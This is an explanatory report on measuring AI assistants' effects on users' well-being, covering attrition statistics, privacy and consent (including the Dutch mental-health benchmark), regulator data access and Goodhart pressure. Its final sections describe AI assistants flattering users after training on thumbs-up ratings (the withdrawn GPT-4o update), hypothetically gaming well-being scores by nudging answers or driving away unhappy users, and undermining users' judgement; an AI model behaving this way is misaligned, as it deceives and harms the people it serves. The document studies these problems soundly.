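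The trials suggest that using an assistant for a few weeks changes the average adult's general well-being very little. The two trials that could have detected an effect smaller than 0.1 on well-being found none. Narrower outcomes changed more: how attached people felt to the assistant, whose advice they preferred, how satisfied they were with their friends, and what they could do unaided. A developer that tracked only a broad well-being score would probably miss such differences between versions of its assistant. Effects may also be larger in people with symptoms, as in the three-week trial in which ordinary ChatGPT reduced scores on a depression questionnaire.

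These experiments don't show what happens over years. Even a month may be too short for the novelty of a tool to wear off. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) gives this as a reason for running a trial of AI exercise companions for six months. Participants spend a later part of that time without the companions, because some kinds of encouragement weaken people's own motivation once the encouragement stops. Few trials of general assistants have used a similar design.

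Longer trials would still miss effects that spread from one person to another. If a woman's friends all take their questions to an assistant, she may become lonelier even if she never uses one. If she did use one and gave it up for a deactivation experiment, her friends would still be asking ChatGPT. Her loneliness would hardly change, although it might fall a good deal if they all gave it up together. To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign whole groups of friends, workplaces or towns.

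## Users who drop out or stop answering

Randomly assigned groups stay alike only if the same sorts of people in each keep answering, and in long studies many people stop. Anthropic heard back from 624 of 2,192 Claude users after six months, and Zhang and colleagues heard back from 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users after about a year. How much this distorts the results depends largely on why people stopped.

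### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians sort missing answers into three kinds, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Suppose a company asks users of its assistant in January, and again in June, how lonely they are.

Ana answers both times, but a server fault deletes one June survey in ten, including hers. The fault affects lonely and sociable users equally often, so her answer is missing completely at random. The company has fewer answers, but their average is still a fair estimate.

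If young users are lonelier than older ones but less likely to answer a survey about loneliness, the average loneliness among those who reply will be too low. The company can correct this by giving young users' replies more weight, as long as it knows everyone's age and the users who reply are about as lonely as users of the same age who don't. Statisticians call the absent answers "missing at random", which is a confusing name because whether an answer is missing depends on the user's age.

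Carol's marriage ends in May. By June she is lonelier than ever and can't face a survey about it. Her age, January score and use of the assistant look like those of women who replied. Her answer is missing not at random, because whether she gives it depends on her June score, which the company can't see.

The company can't tell from its data whether it has lost mostly people like Ben or mostly people like Carol, because they differ in the scores it never collected. It can only make cases like Carol's rarer by knowing more about its users. If she had answered a short question about her mood in May, the company could have compared her with other people whose mood had just dropped.

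Dropout can be related to what a study measures even when the reason for it seems unrelated. A year after Zhang and colleagues' first survey, nearly 60% of the participants were no longer active on Prolific, the paid-survey website where the researchers had found them. That left about 478 people to contact, and 439 of them answered. With other characteristics held equal, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start had about 37% lower odds of returning, and people whose initial well-being was one standard deviation higher had about 27% lower odds. The researchers could adjust for both because they had measured them in the first survey, but they could not check whether people whose well-being changed during the year were also more likely to drop out.

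### Users who leave the assistant

Leaving a study is different from leaving the product. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang's second survey, 108 no longer used the chatbots. A company that surveyed people only inside its app would have missed all 108. Its sample would also have overrepresented people who were heavier users at the start, since they were more likely to keep using the chatbots.

Companies call the loss of customers churn and usually regard it as bad, but a user who leaves may be better off, worse off, or about the same. A man who talked to an assistant every night after moving to a new city may stop because he has made friends, because he is too depressed to talk to anyone, or because he got bored. He may also have switched to another company's assistant and be using it just as much.

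Suppose a company tests three versions of an assistant on 100 people each, all starting with a loneliness score of 50. With version A, nobody's score changes and everyone stays. With version B, 40 people improve to a score of 40 and leave. With version C, 10 people worsen to a score of 70 and leave.

| Version | Users who leave | Average of remaining users | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
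| A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| C | 10 | 50 | 52 |

A survey of current users would show no difference between the three versions. If the company then chose the version that kept the most users, it would pick A and reject B, even though only B helped anybody.

A question on the cancellation page would help a little, but many people never cancel and just stop opening the app. The company then has to decide how long an absence must last to count as leaving. A thirty-day limit would count a teacher who uses the assistant to plan lessons as leaving every July and returning every September.

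Therapy researchers have the same problem. In their meta-analysis, de Jong and colleagues also counted patients who had fewer than three sessions as dropouts, so someone who stopped after two sessions because they felt better counts the same as someone who gave up in despair.

### The 1,568 people Anthropic did not hear from

In Anthropic's study, the average score for how capable people felt fell from 4.21 in March to 4.12 in September. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, both averages cover the same 624 people, who completed both surveys, so the drop reflects a change in how they rated themselves. The averages don't show what happened to the other 1,568 people, and Faisal reports that outside experts were concerned about how few people answered the follow-up.

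Let $\delta$ be the average change among them. The change among all 2,192 is then

$$\frac{624 \times (-0.09) + 1568 \times \delta}{2192} \approx -0.026 + 0.715\,\delta$$

| Average change among the 1,568 | Average change among all 2,192 |
|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.17 |
| −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0 | −0.03 |
| +0.04 | 0.00 |
| +0.10 | +0.05 |

This is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how a result changes as an untestable assumption changes. An average rise of about 0.04 points among the people who didn't answer in September would cancel the overall fall, and that would happen if only one in 28 of them moved up by one point and the rest stayed the same. An average fall of 0.20 points among them would nearly double the overall fall.

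Whether these people ignored the September survey or never received it affects how to interpret the result, though not the arithmetic. If Anthropic had chosen at random whom to invite back, the people it left out would probably have changed about as much as those it invited, and the only concern would be the invited people who didn't answer.

Worst-case bounds go further and assume nothing about the missing people except that their scores lie somewhere on the scale. If a share $m$ of the scores is missing and the rest average $\bar{y}$, the true average $\mu$ satisfies

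$$(1-m)\,\bar{y} + m\,y_{\min} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; (1-m)\,\bar{y} + m\,y_{\max}$$

The September average for everyone lies between 1.89 and 4.75, because 71.5% of people are missing, those who answered averaged 4.12, and the scale runs from 1 to 5. If the missing people had also averaged 4.21 in March, the overall average could have fallen by as much as 2.32 points or risen by as much as 0.54.

It is implausible that all 1,568 people dropped to the bottom of the scale, so these bounds are too cautious to be much use here. The gap between them is $m\,(y_{\max} - y_{\min})$. Even with 5% of answers missing, it would be 0.2 points, more than twice the fall that Anthropic found. Worst-case bounds are more useful when the effect is large and few answers are missing.

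An analyst can narrow the range by making a stronger assumption. The score fell most among 18- to 24-year-olds, by about 0.27 points. If the average change among the missing people was no larger than that in either direction, the overall change lies between −0.22 and +0.17. This range is more useful, though it still includes zero, and a critic could reasonably ask why the scores of people who stopped answering should have changed no more, on average, than those of the young people who stayed.

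### Adjusting for the people who left

Weighting is the correction that would work in Ben's case. Researchers estimate each person's chance of answering and weight each reply by the inverse of that chance. If one in four young users replies, each of their replies counts four times.

Age is an obvious thing to weight by. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui, in *Panel Attrition, Data Imputation and Age Patterns in Subjective Ill-being*, studied the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey that returns to the same people. They found high attrition, with the highest rates among the young, particularly those who had done their first interview online. If young Claude users were also harder to reach a second time, the 0.09 understates the fall. Suppose people under 25 made up a fifth of the March sample but only a tenth of those who answered in September, and that their scores fell by 0.27 while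 everyone else's fell by 0.07. The unweighted fall would be

$$0.1 \times 0.27 + 0.9 \times 0.07 = 0.09$$

With the March proportions, it becomes $0.2 \times 0.27 + 0.8 \times 0.07 = 0.11$. The shares are invented, but Anthropic knows the real ones. The correction assumes that young people who didn't answer changed as much as young people who did. It also becomes unstable when very few people in a group reply, because one unusual person's answers may then count for fifty people.

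Imputation fills in the missing scores instead. In multiple imputation, software predicts each missing score from the person's other answers, adds a random error, and repeats this to produce perhaps twenty complete sets of data. The differences between the sets show how much uncertainty the predictions add. Much like weighting, the method assumes that a person who didn't answer resembles people with similar records who did. So it would still make Carol look too cheerful, because it would predict her June score from the scores of women whose marriages had mostly lasted.

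A cruder method carries each person's last answer forward, as if nothing had changed since. In a trial of a treatment expected to help, this is often cautious because it gives the treatment no credit for improvement after a patient leaves. In a study of whether an assistant harms people, it can understate harm, because someone who got worse after her last answer counts as unharmed. Blanchflower and colleagues tried all three methods, found strengths and weaknesses in each, and concluded that some such adjustment was worthwhile.

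A selection model is meant to correct for people like Carol. It combines an equation for who answers with an equation for the outcome, and estimates whether unmeasured reasons for answering are linked with unmeasured influences on the outcome. For the correction to be convincing, researchers need a variable that affects people's chance of answering but is otherwise unrelated to their outcome.

Random reminders would serve well. Suppose a company sends one email to half its users, and 30% of them reply, with an average loneliness of 40. It sends five emails to the other half, and 50% reply, with an average of 42. The people who replied only because of the extra emails must have averaged

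$$\frac{0.5 \times 42 - 0.3 \times 40}{0.2} = 45$$

If the emails didn't affect anyone's mood, people who replied reluctantly are clearly lonelier than those who replied willingly, and it is reasonable to suspect that people who ignored all five emails are lonelier still.

Zhang and colleagues used James Heckman's selection model, but they had no random reminders. They relied partly on how many tasks each person had successfully completed on Prolific. People one standard deviation higher on this count had twice the odds of returning. But someone who fills in hundreds of paid surveys may be short of work or spend a lot of time at home, and either could affect well-being. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't remove bias from unobserved causes.

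### Dropout and broken rules in a trial

Attrition is especially harmful to a randomised trial when one group loses more people than the other. When Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users in a randomised trial to give up AI, 500 of 625 participants completed the final survey. In the group that gave up AI for fourteen days, 86% completed it, compared with 74% in the control group, which gave up AI for one day. Payment may explain some of the difference. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but people who kept to the break earned another $80 in the fourteen-day group and only $5.71 in the control group.

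The trial's main result was that loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. Suppose this was also the difference among the people who completed the final survey, and that the people who left the fourteen-day group did as well as those who stayed. How different would the 82 people who left the control group have to be to cancel the result? They make up 25.7% of that group, so they would need to have become less lonely than those who stayed by

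$$\frac{0.10}{0.257} \approx 0.39 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That is about 4 points on a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10, which seems a lot for two weeks. But the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so a difference of less than half a point would make it insignificant. The people who left could equally have become lonelier, in which case the trial underestimated the benefit of the break.

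The main analysis is a little less vulnerable to dropout than this calculation suggests, because it also uses the answers people gave before they left. But it assumes that answers are missing at random. Zhao and colleagues checked the result with a weighted comparison of final scores, which gave a similar estimate but depends on a similar assumption. In the follow-up two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, but the follow-up included only 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the control group.

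Some people stayed in the trial but did not avoid AI for as long as the researchers asked. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group kept to their break, compared with 92% of the control group, whose break lasted one day. This gap is unsurprising, since the shorter break is much easier to keep.

It might seem sensible to leave out everyone who broke the rules, but that would undo the random assignment. Suppose the break has no effect at all. In each group of 100 people, 80 have a loneliness score of 40, and the other 20 score 50 and rely on AI so heavily that they couldn't go two weeks without it. Both groups average 42. All 20 of the lonelier people fail the fourteen-day break, but only 8 of them fail the one-day break. Among the people who kept to the rules, the fourteen-day group averages 40 and the control group averages

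$$\frac{80 \times 40 + 12 \times 50}{92} \approx 41.3$$

Giving up AI would appear to reduce loneliness by 1.3 points (0.13 standard deviations), which is more than the trial found. This apparent reduction would arise only because the loneliest people were easier to exclude from the group that gave up AI than from the other group.

Researchers avoid this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did. This measures the effect of asking people to give up AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of giving it up. If the people who broke the rules got no benefit and everyone else benefited equally, the effect on those who kept to the break would be about $0.10 / 0.81 \approx 0.12$.

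The rule-breakers probably got some benefit, though, since someone who sent ChatGPT one message on the thirteenth day counts as a rule-breaker just as much as someone who used it throughout. That would put the true figure closer to 0.10. But the researchers may have missed some use, because their check of ChatGPT accounts could not detect use of Gemini on a phone, and a participant who admitted it could lose $80. If only 60% had kept to the break, the same calculation would give 0.17.

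### Getting the missing answers

The best remedy is to lose fewer answers in the first place, as England's talking-therapy programme did in its pilot. Before expanding the programme nationally, the government tried it at two services, in Doncaster and in Newham, east London. Patients filled in short questionnaires about depression and anxiety at every session, and a longer one only at the start and end of treatment. In 2009, David Clark and colleagues reported that the short questionnaires gave an end-of-treatment score for the great majority of patients, because when someone stopped coming, the services still had a score from their last session. Many more patients had no final score on the longer questionnaire.

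Patients who never filled in the final long questionnaire had improved less on the short ones than patients who did. A clinic that measured people only at the start and end would therefore have overestimated how well its patients did. The difference may be partly because people who left early had less treatment, but their results still belong in the average. A clinic may also leave out some scores deliberately once its income or reputation depends on them.

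An assistant could likewise ask one or two questions a month, so that the company would have a fairly recent score for anyone who left. That score wouldn't show what happened to the user afterwards. A patient's last session is at least the end of her treatment, but someone who stops using an assistant because she is getting worse may get much worse in the following months. Frequent questions could also annoy users so much that they ignore all of them.

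A company could learn about people who have left by picking a small random sample of them and trying hard to reach each one, by phone or with a generous payment. Anthropic could choose 300 of the 1,568. If nearly all of them answered, each would represent about five missing people, and the company would no longer need to assume that people who stopped answering resemble people who didn't. But it would need to assume that people answer a caller the same way they answer a form. That is doubtful for questions about loneliness, because some people will admit more on a screen than to a stranger.

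Some of the 300 would remain out of reach. If 30 of them did, they would represent about 7% of the original 2,192 people, and the worst-case bounds on the September average would be about 0.3 points apart instead of 2.9, before allowing for sampling error. A good interviewer working to reach those 30 people would reduce the uncertainty more than another thousand replies from satisfied users.

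## Privacy, consent and access to the data

A company can only learn that a user has become lonelier if it knows that her survey answers in January and June came from the same person. It therefore needs an identifier, such as an account number, which links her answers to each other and perhaps to her conversations. The usual ways of protecting privacy remove this link. If the company also wants to phone users who stop answering surveys, it has to keep their phone numbers alongside their loneliness scores.

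Anonymous surveys can't show how individual users change. If a company runs two and finds that 10% of users are severely lonely in each, the same people may have been lonely both times, or everyone who was lonely in the first survey may have recovered while others became lonely. Anonymous surveys also measure changes in the average less precisely. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.69, as in de Jong's therapy studies, a company that draws a new random sample each time needs about 3.2 times as many people for the same precision as one that follows the same people.

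A common compromise is pseudonymisation, which replaces each name with a code. The company can then compare two answers under the same code without knowing whose they are. But the details under each code accumulate. Someone who knows that a colleague is 52, joined in March and spent most of May in hospital may find only one record that fits, and could then read that person's depression scores. European law therefore treats such records as personal data for anyone who could reasonably trace them to a person. A company also needs explicit consent to use data about someone's health, unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies.

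### What each method gives up

The most cautious option is to release only summaries of conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, Anthropic Insights, has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The software groups similar answers, drops any group with too few users, and reports a description and a count for each remaining group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out three tests for such data, taken from draft European guidelines. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to match it to information about the same person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual.

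These summaries show what people do with Claude but not what happens to those people over time. Each study draws its own random sample, so nobody can follow a user from one study to the next. Anthropic considers this a privacy protection and says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported research that follows people over time.

Researchers can also recruit people who consent to having their data linked, usually for pay. Anthropic does a version of this with its survey tool, Anthropic Interviewer. Its terms for sessions since 23 March 2026 allow the company to combine a user's answers with automated summaries of how she uses Claude, and to compare her answers across several studies. Depending on her choices during the session, Anthropic may also publish her answers without identifying details, or share her answers and account data with selected outsiders such as researchers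 or journalists. The main drawback of asking for consent is a self-selected sample, since people with the most to hide are probably the least willing to join. In the trial that asked ChatGPT users to give up AI, only 326 of the 625 participants shared their usage records. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk to a chatbot differently if they know someone is logging their conversations.

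Donated chat histories avoid some of that problem because people wrote them before they knew about the study. They may also go back years, which helps when it is too late to observe someone's early use. But donors can delete embarrassing conversations first, and the histories don't include measurements such as loneliness scores unless a researcher collected them at the time. They can also reveal a lot about people who haven't agreed to share their information, such as the husband of a woman who donates a year of conversations about her marriage.

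Analysis on the user's own device would prevent the company from linking her survey answers to her conversations. Her phone could store her monthly answers, work out whether her mood tends to drop after weeks of heavy use, and send back only the result. But the researchers could not return to the original records if they later thought of a better question, or read a few conversations to check for mistakes. Someone who uses a laptop at work and a phone at home would have two incomplete records. And if the company already keeps all of a user's conversations on its servers, analysing them on her phone protects little except her survey answers.

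### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Take two sets of data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one person's answers. A method $M$ of producing results meets the limit if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one person's answers can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. If a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana is severely lonely, the published figure can raise his estimate to at most 52.5%.

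To meet the limit, the company adds a random error to the result. Suppose it wants to publish the share of $n$ users who are severely lonely. One person can change that share by at most $1/n$, so the company draws the error from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with scale

$$b = \frac{1}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scale of the noise is 0.1 for 100 people, or 10 percentage points, so a true share of 10% could easily come out as 0% or 20%. For 100,000 people the scale is 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, far smaller than the ordinary sampling error of about 0.1 points.

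Repeated surveys weaken this protection because their values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After twelve monthly surveys at 0.1 each, the total is 1.2, and the neighbour's estimate could rise from 50% to 77%. To keep the total for the year at 0.1, the company has to divide that privacy budget by twelve, which makes the noise in each survey twelve times larger.

| People surveyed | Noise scale, one survey a year | Noise scale, each of twelve surveys |
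|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 120 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.01 points | 0.12 points |

An effect of $d = 0.02$ would raise the share of severely lonely users from 10% to about 10.35%. With 100,000 people in each of two groups, a company could probably detect that in a single survey. If it ran twelve monthly surveys instead, noise and sampling error together would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 0.27 percentage points in each survey, so the company could easily miss the effect in any given month. It could still average the twelve surveys, but it would learn little about when the harm began.

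Noise of this kind protects people from readers of the results, but the company that adds it still holds every answer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore mention local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds the noise before sending anything. Stanley Warner proposed the simplest version in 1965 for survey questions that people might not answer truthfully. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each phone would report the true answer 52.5% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The company can use these odds to estimate the overall share, but with 100,000 people the typical error would be about 3.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 100 million people, which only the largest companies could manage.

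### The Dutch benchmark

The Netherlands tried to collect mental health patients' outcome scores nationally, but later destroyed them. In 2010 the national associations of mental health providers and health insurers agreed that every institution would use routine outcome monitoring (ROM) and send the results to a central database run by a new foundation, Stichting Benchmark GGZ (SBG). SBG compared each patient's scores at the start and end of treatment and ranked providers by average improvement. The insurers wanted to use the results when they negotiated contracts, and the health minister hoped eventually to tie payment to outcomes.

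A questionnaire that patients had filled in to help their own treatment now served two other purposes, and most patients had never agreed to this. For *Recht op ROM?* (2016), the clinicians Van der Heijden, Van Ee and Grootens asked around at various institutions and hospitals. They found that almost none requested explicit consent before sending scores to SBG, and that staff at some believed patients had no right to object. Some institutions sent only total scores, while others sent the answer to every question. Institutions often took more care over consent when they used the same data for scientific research, even though only a few researchers would see the data and an internal committee usually reviewed the project.

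Van der Heijden and colleagues suspected that the motive was partly financial, because insurers cut the budgets of institutions that delivered too few scores. They also argued that the scores were medical data under Dutch law. The law allowed exceptions to consent when asking was impractical or could not reasonably be expected, but patients still in treatment would be easy to ask. SBG defended itself by saying that it received only pseudonymised data, which nobody could trace to a patient. According to the three clinicians, a television documentary had shown in 2014 that someone with access to several systems could trace it.

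The Netherlands Court of Audit then questioned whether the data were good enough for their purpose. Its report *Bekostiging van de curatieve geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2017) found that the scores were subjective, incomplete and not comparable between providers. At the end of 2015, institutions supplied both a first and a last score for only 47% of treatments, and SBG thought 50 to 70% was the most it could expect. An institution that treated homeless people with drug addictions would look worse than one whose patients had jobs and degrees. The main index meant to correct for such differences explained 6.5% of the variation in how much treatment individual patients received, and the auditors saw no prospect of improving it. They also objected that a score at the end of treatment leaves out long-term recovery, and warned that providers might start to manipulate the scores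 if contracts depended on them.

The auditors acknowledged that the benchmark had drawn more attention to the quality of care, and they did not want to abolish ROM. They advised the minister to take more time before linking payment to outcomes, and SBG's reply, *Over ROM en benchmarken* (De Beurs, 2017), describes the advice the same way. But in February 2017 a group of patients, psychiatrists, nurses and psychologists called for an end to compulsory delivery of the data, and in June the group took SBG to court.

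That May the government had said that institutions could still send data if patients consented (Marijnissen and Van Rijn, 2017). Consent was not always freely given. Two members of parliament asked the health minister, Edith Schippers, about a provider that had told patients to pay €45 if they did not fill in the questionnaires (Diertens, Verhoeven and Schippers, 2017). Schippers called this unacceptable and said the provider had never collected the money and had since changed its policy. The members also asked whether a target of 30% would suit voluntary participation better than the agreed 50%. She answered that a higher percentage makes the data more representative. That is usually true, but a patient who answers to avoid a charge may tick boxes without reading them.

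On 2 August 2017 a judge allowed SBG to continue. The ruling was preliminary and held only that the campaigners had not made it sufficiently plausible that the scores were personal data. Even so, by October 175 institutions had stopped sending scores, according to the minister's answers in Kooiman, Diertens and Schippers (2017), and insurers were no longer strictly enforcing the 50% target. The Dutch trade publication Skipr reported that the sector's organisations decided that autumn to resume measuring outcomes for their own improvement, but not for a national benchmark or for insurers' purchasing. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2018), the state secretary advised everyone to get explicit consent until the privacy regulator had reached a decision.

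By the end of May 2019, when the regulator gave its view, SBG had closed and a new quality institute, Akwa GGZ, had taken over a reduced version of SBG's data. The regulator considered the pseudonymised scores to be personal data that Akwa needed patients' consent to use. Akwa locked the dataset and later decided to destroy it, explaining on its website that demand for the old data had in any case fallen sharply, as Skipr reported. In December the regulator reprimanded Akwa but did not impose a fine because SBG no longer existed, according to MLex's *Dutch health association Akwa GGZ gets warning on patient data processing* (2019). Akwa's replacement system is voluntary and accepts only data that patients have explicitly agreed to share.

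SBG won in court but lost eight years of data. If it had asked for consent from the start, it would probably have had scores for fewer than 47% of treatments, with the attrition problems that follow, but it could have kept those scores. The request would also have had to name each use, because a patient may be happy to share a score with her therapist but not with an insurer. Likewise, an AI company that collects loneliness scores for research needs consent that names any later use, such as triggering alarms or training a model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people review and change their permissions during a study, instead of a form they sign once.

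Dutch law sometimes allows patient data to be collected without consent. Computable's *AP begrenst gebruik ggz-gegevens* (2022) reports that the regulator allowed the national healthcare authority to require patient information from mental health providers, to help calculate the cost of care. In return, the authority promised to use the data only for that purpose, delete them after two years and not link them with other records such as insurance claims. A court let the collection continue. These promises protect patients, but they would also rule out most research that follows people over many years.

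### Who can check a company's findings

Outside researchers who want to know how people use AI assistants mostly depend on what companies publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot meant to give them more control. Labs at Stanford and Oxford took part, as did METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with programmers. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic Insights applied them to about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. The pilot excluded business customers' data.

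The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, although this finding relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. When Anthropic published its account in August, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up.

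The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. In each study, Anthropic altered or withheld groups of conversations that made up less than 5% of the total, mostly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards. Before releasing the groups to the public, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they worked out that one group of conversations involved a particular open-source project.

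The researchers were independent in choosing questions and drawing conclusions, but much less so in checking the data. Anthropic drew the samples, ran the tool and made the final decision on what to share. The researchers could not read any conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but people use AI more casually there, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them. In an earlier check, the tool's descriptions did not fit about 3% of conversations. That check covered only topics, and nobody had validated the tool's judgements of users' emotions.

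For studying user outcomes, the pilot's larger gap is that it treated each conversation separately. The Oxford group can't tell whether warm replies made people more cheerful or cheerful people drew warmer replies, and it has no information on how anyone felt a week later. A stronger arrangement would let outsiders submit an analysis to run on consenting users' linked surveys and usage records. They would receive only averages with noise added, and could send an auditor to confirm how the company chose the sample. National statistics offices already let approved researchers work with linked records in secure facilities. But Anthropic found even its simpler pilot slow and labour-intensive, and has not yet decided how far it can expand the work.

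Regulators can require companies to provide information that researchers can only request. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. Among other things, the companies had to describe how they measure, test for and monitor harm before and after a product's release. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

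An order to hand over data covers only information the company already has. A company that never asked its teenage users whether they were lonely can truthfully reply that it has no data, while one that asked and found a problem has to hand over evidence that may later be used against it in court. Companies would have less reason to avoid asking if a regulator required all of them to run the same survey on a random sample of consenting users.

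California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to report crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from 1 July 2027. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Their annual reports must include the number of referrals they made and the procedures they follow, and the office will publish the data.

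The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the company may have twice as many users, better detection or more users in distress. The reports are also not allowed to contain personal information about users, so they can't show whether anyone called the crisis line or felt better afterwards. The European Union's Digital Services Act could offer more, since it lets approved researchers request internal data about risks to society. However, the Act covers an assistant only if the European Commission has designated that assistant as a very large platform or search engine.

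### Whether to watch at all

Some people don't want anyone to track their wellbeing, however good the safeguards. A man may tell an assistant about his drinking because it feels like talking to no one. If he learns that the company estimates his mental state every week, he may stop, and lose a place where he could talk about it. This could happen even if he is wrong about who reads his messages. Monitoring would then harm the people it was meant to protect and distort the data. Suppose 5% of users mention suicidal thoughts, and a fifth of them stop doing so when the company announces its monitoring. The measured rate falls to 4%, which looks like an improvement although nobody feels better.

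It is unknown how often an invitation to join a linked study would make users more guarded, but a company could find out by inviting a random half of its users. It could then compare how often people in each half raise sensitive subjects, using only totals. A lower rate in the invited half would be evidence of this effect.

One argument for studying users' conversations is that companies already store most of them. If no one studies them, users are just as exposed to leaks and court orders, and nobody learns whether the product is hurting them. An assistant with a very small average effect on loneliness could leave millions more people severely lonely, and no one would notice without outcome data. Anthropic makes a similar argument for releasing data, while accepting that exposing users' private information can do serious harm.

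The privacy objection to monitoring is much stronger against alarms than against research. An alarm works only if the company monitors everyone and can identify who set it off, whereas research can use volunteers and leave other users unmonitored. A randomised trial with baseline scores needs about 42,000 people to detect an effect of $d = 0.02$, or roughly one in 24,000 users if the assistant has a billion. The volunteers would differ from other users, but random assignment among them would still give a fair comparison.

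Volunteers also need to know who will see their answers. Anthropic's terms for its survey tool allow staff who need the answers to read them, and its safety team may review a session that its systems flag. The company has good reasons to review a session if someone threatens violence. But a woman deciding whether to admit that she has started drinking again would want to know who can read her answers before she gives them. She might reasonably prefer a study run by a university that never tells the company what she said.

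## What happens when a tracked outcome becomes a target

A company that measures how its users are doing will probably want to reward someone for improving the scores. It might pay a bonus to the team whose version of the assistant leaves users least lonely, or train the model on the scores directly. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. Goodhart pressure is the general form of this problem, in which a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to represent once people or systems benefit from changing it.

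### How scores can improve when lives do not

Sometimes the only culprit is chance. Suppose a company runs a separate trial of each of many versions of its assistant and picks the one with the best result. The versions' true effects on loneliness average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03, and each trial has a typical error of 0.05, which is what about 800 people per group would give. If the winner seems to reduce loneliness by 0.10, its expected true benefit is

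$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.05^2} \times 0.10 \approx 0.026$$

Only about a quarter of the measured gain is real, because the winning version probably did well partly by chance. It has a 15% chance of being worse than the average version. Such results are common, since the best of twenty versions will typically seem to reduce loneliness by about 0.11. A bigger trial, or a second trial of the winner with new users, would give a more accurate estimate. With 80,000 people per group, a measured gain of 0.10 would imply a true gain of about 0.097.

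A bigger trial does not help if the team neglects outcomes it doesn't measure. For example, an assistant that answers every recipe request by suggesting that the user call her mother might make people less lonely, but it wouldn't give them the recipes they asked for.

A team can also improve the average outcome by changing who uses the product. It could advertise to sociable people, or make the assistant so unhelpful in a crisis that the unhappiest users leave.

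Finally, an assistant can influence the answers. It could ask about loneliness just after a pleasant conversation, or mention that everyone feels lonely at times, so that a user who would have answered "sometimes" now answers "rarely".

### Ratings as targets

The closest evidence from AI assistants comes from short-term ratings, which developers already use as targets. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The company's early assessment was that this change and others had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

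OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but none of the tests that decided a release measured it, and their research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process. The few expert testers who felt that something was off therefore had only their impressions as evidence. The test results were good and users in the trial approved, and OpenAI relied on those results. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a release over such behaviour even if the evidence is hard to quantify and the trial looks good.

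This is a fairly clear case of OpenAI neglecting something that nobody measured. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because the company changed several things at once and did not say how much each contributed.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude read them for signs that it might be undermining people's judgement, which Anthropic calls disempowerment potential. It could do this by confirming a false belief, telling someone what to value, or taking over a personal decision, for instance by writing a message that a man sends to his girlfriend unchanged. Severe cases were rare, ranging from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for decisions. Mild cases ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the type.

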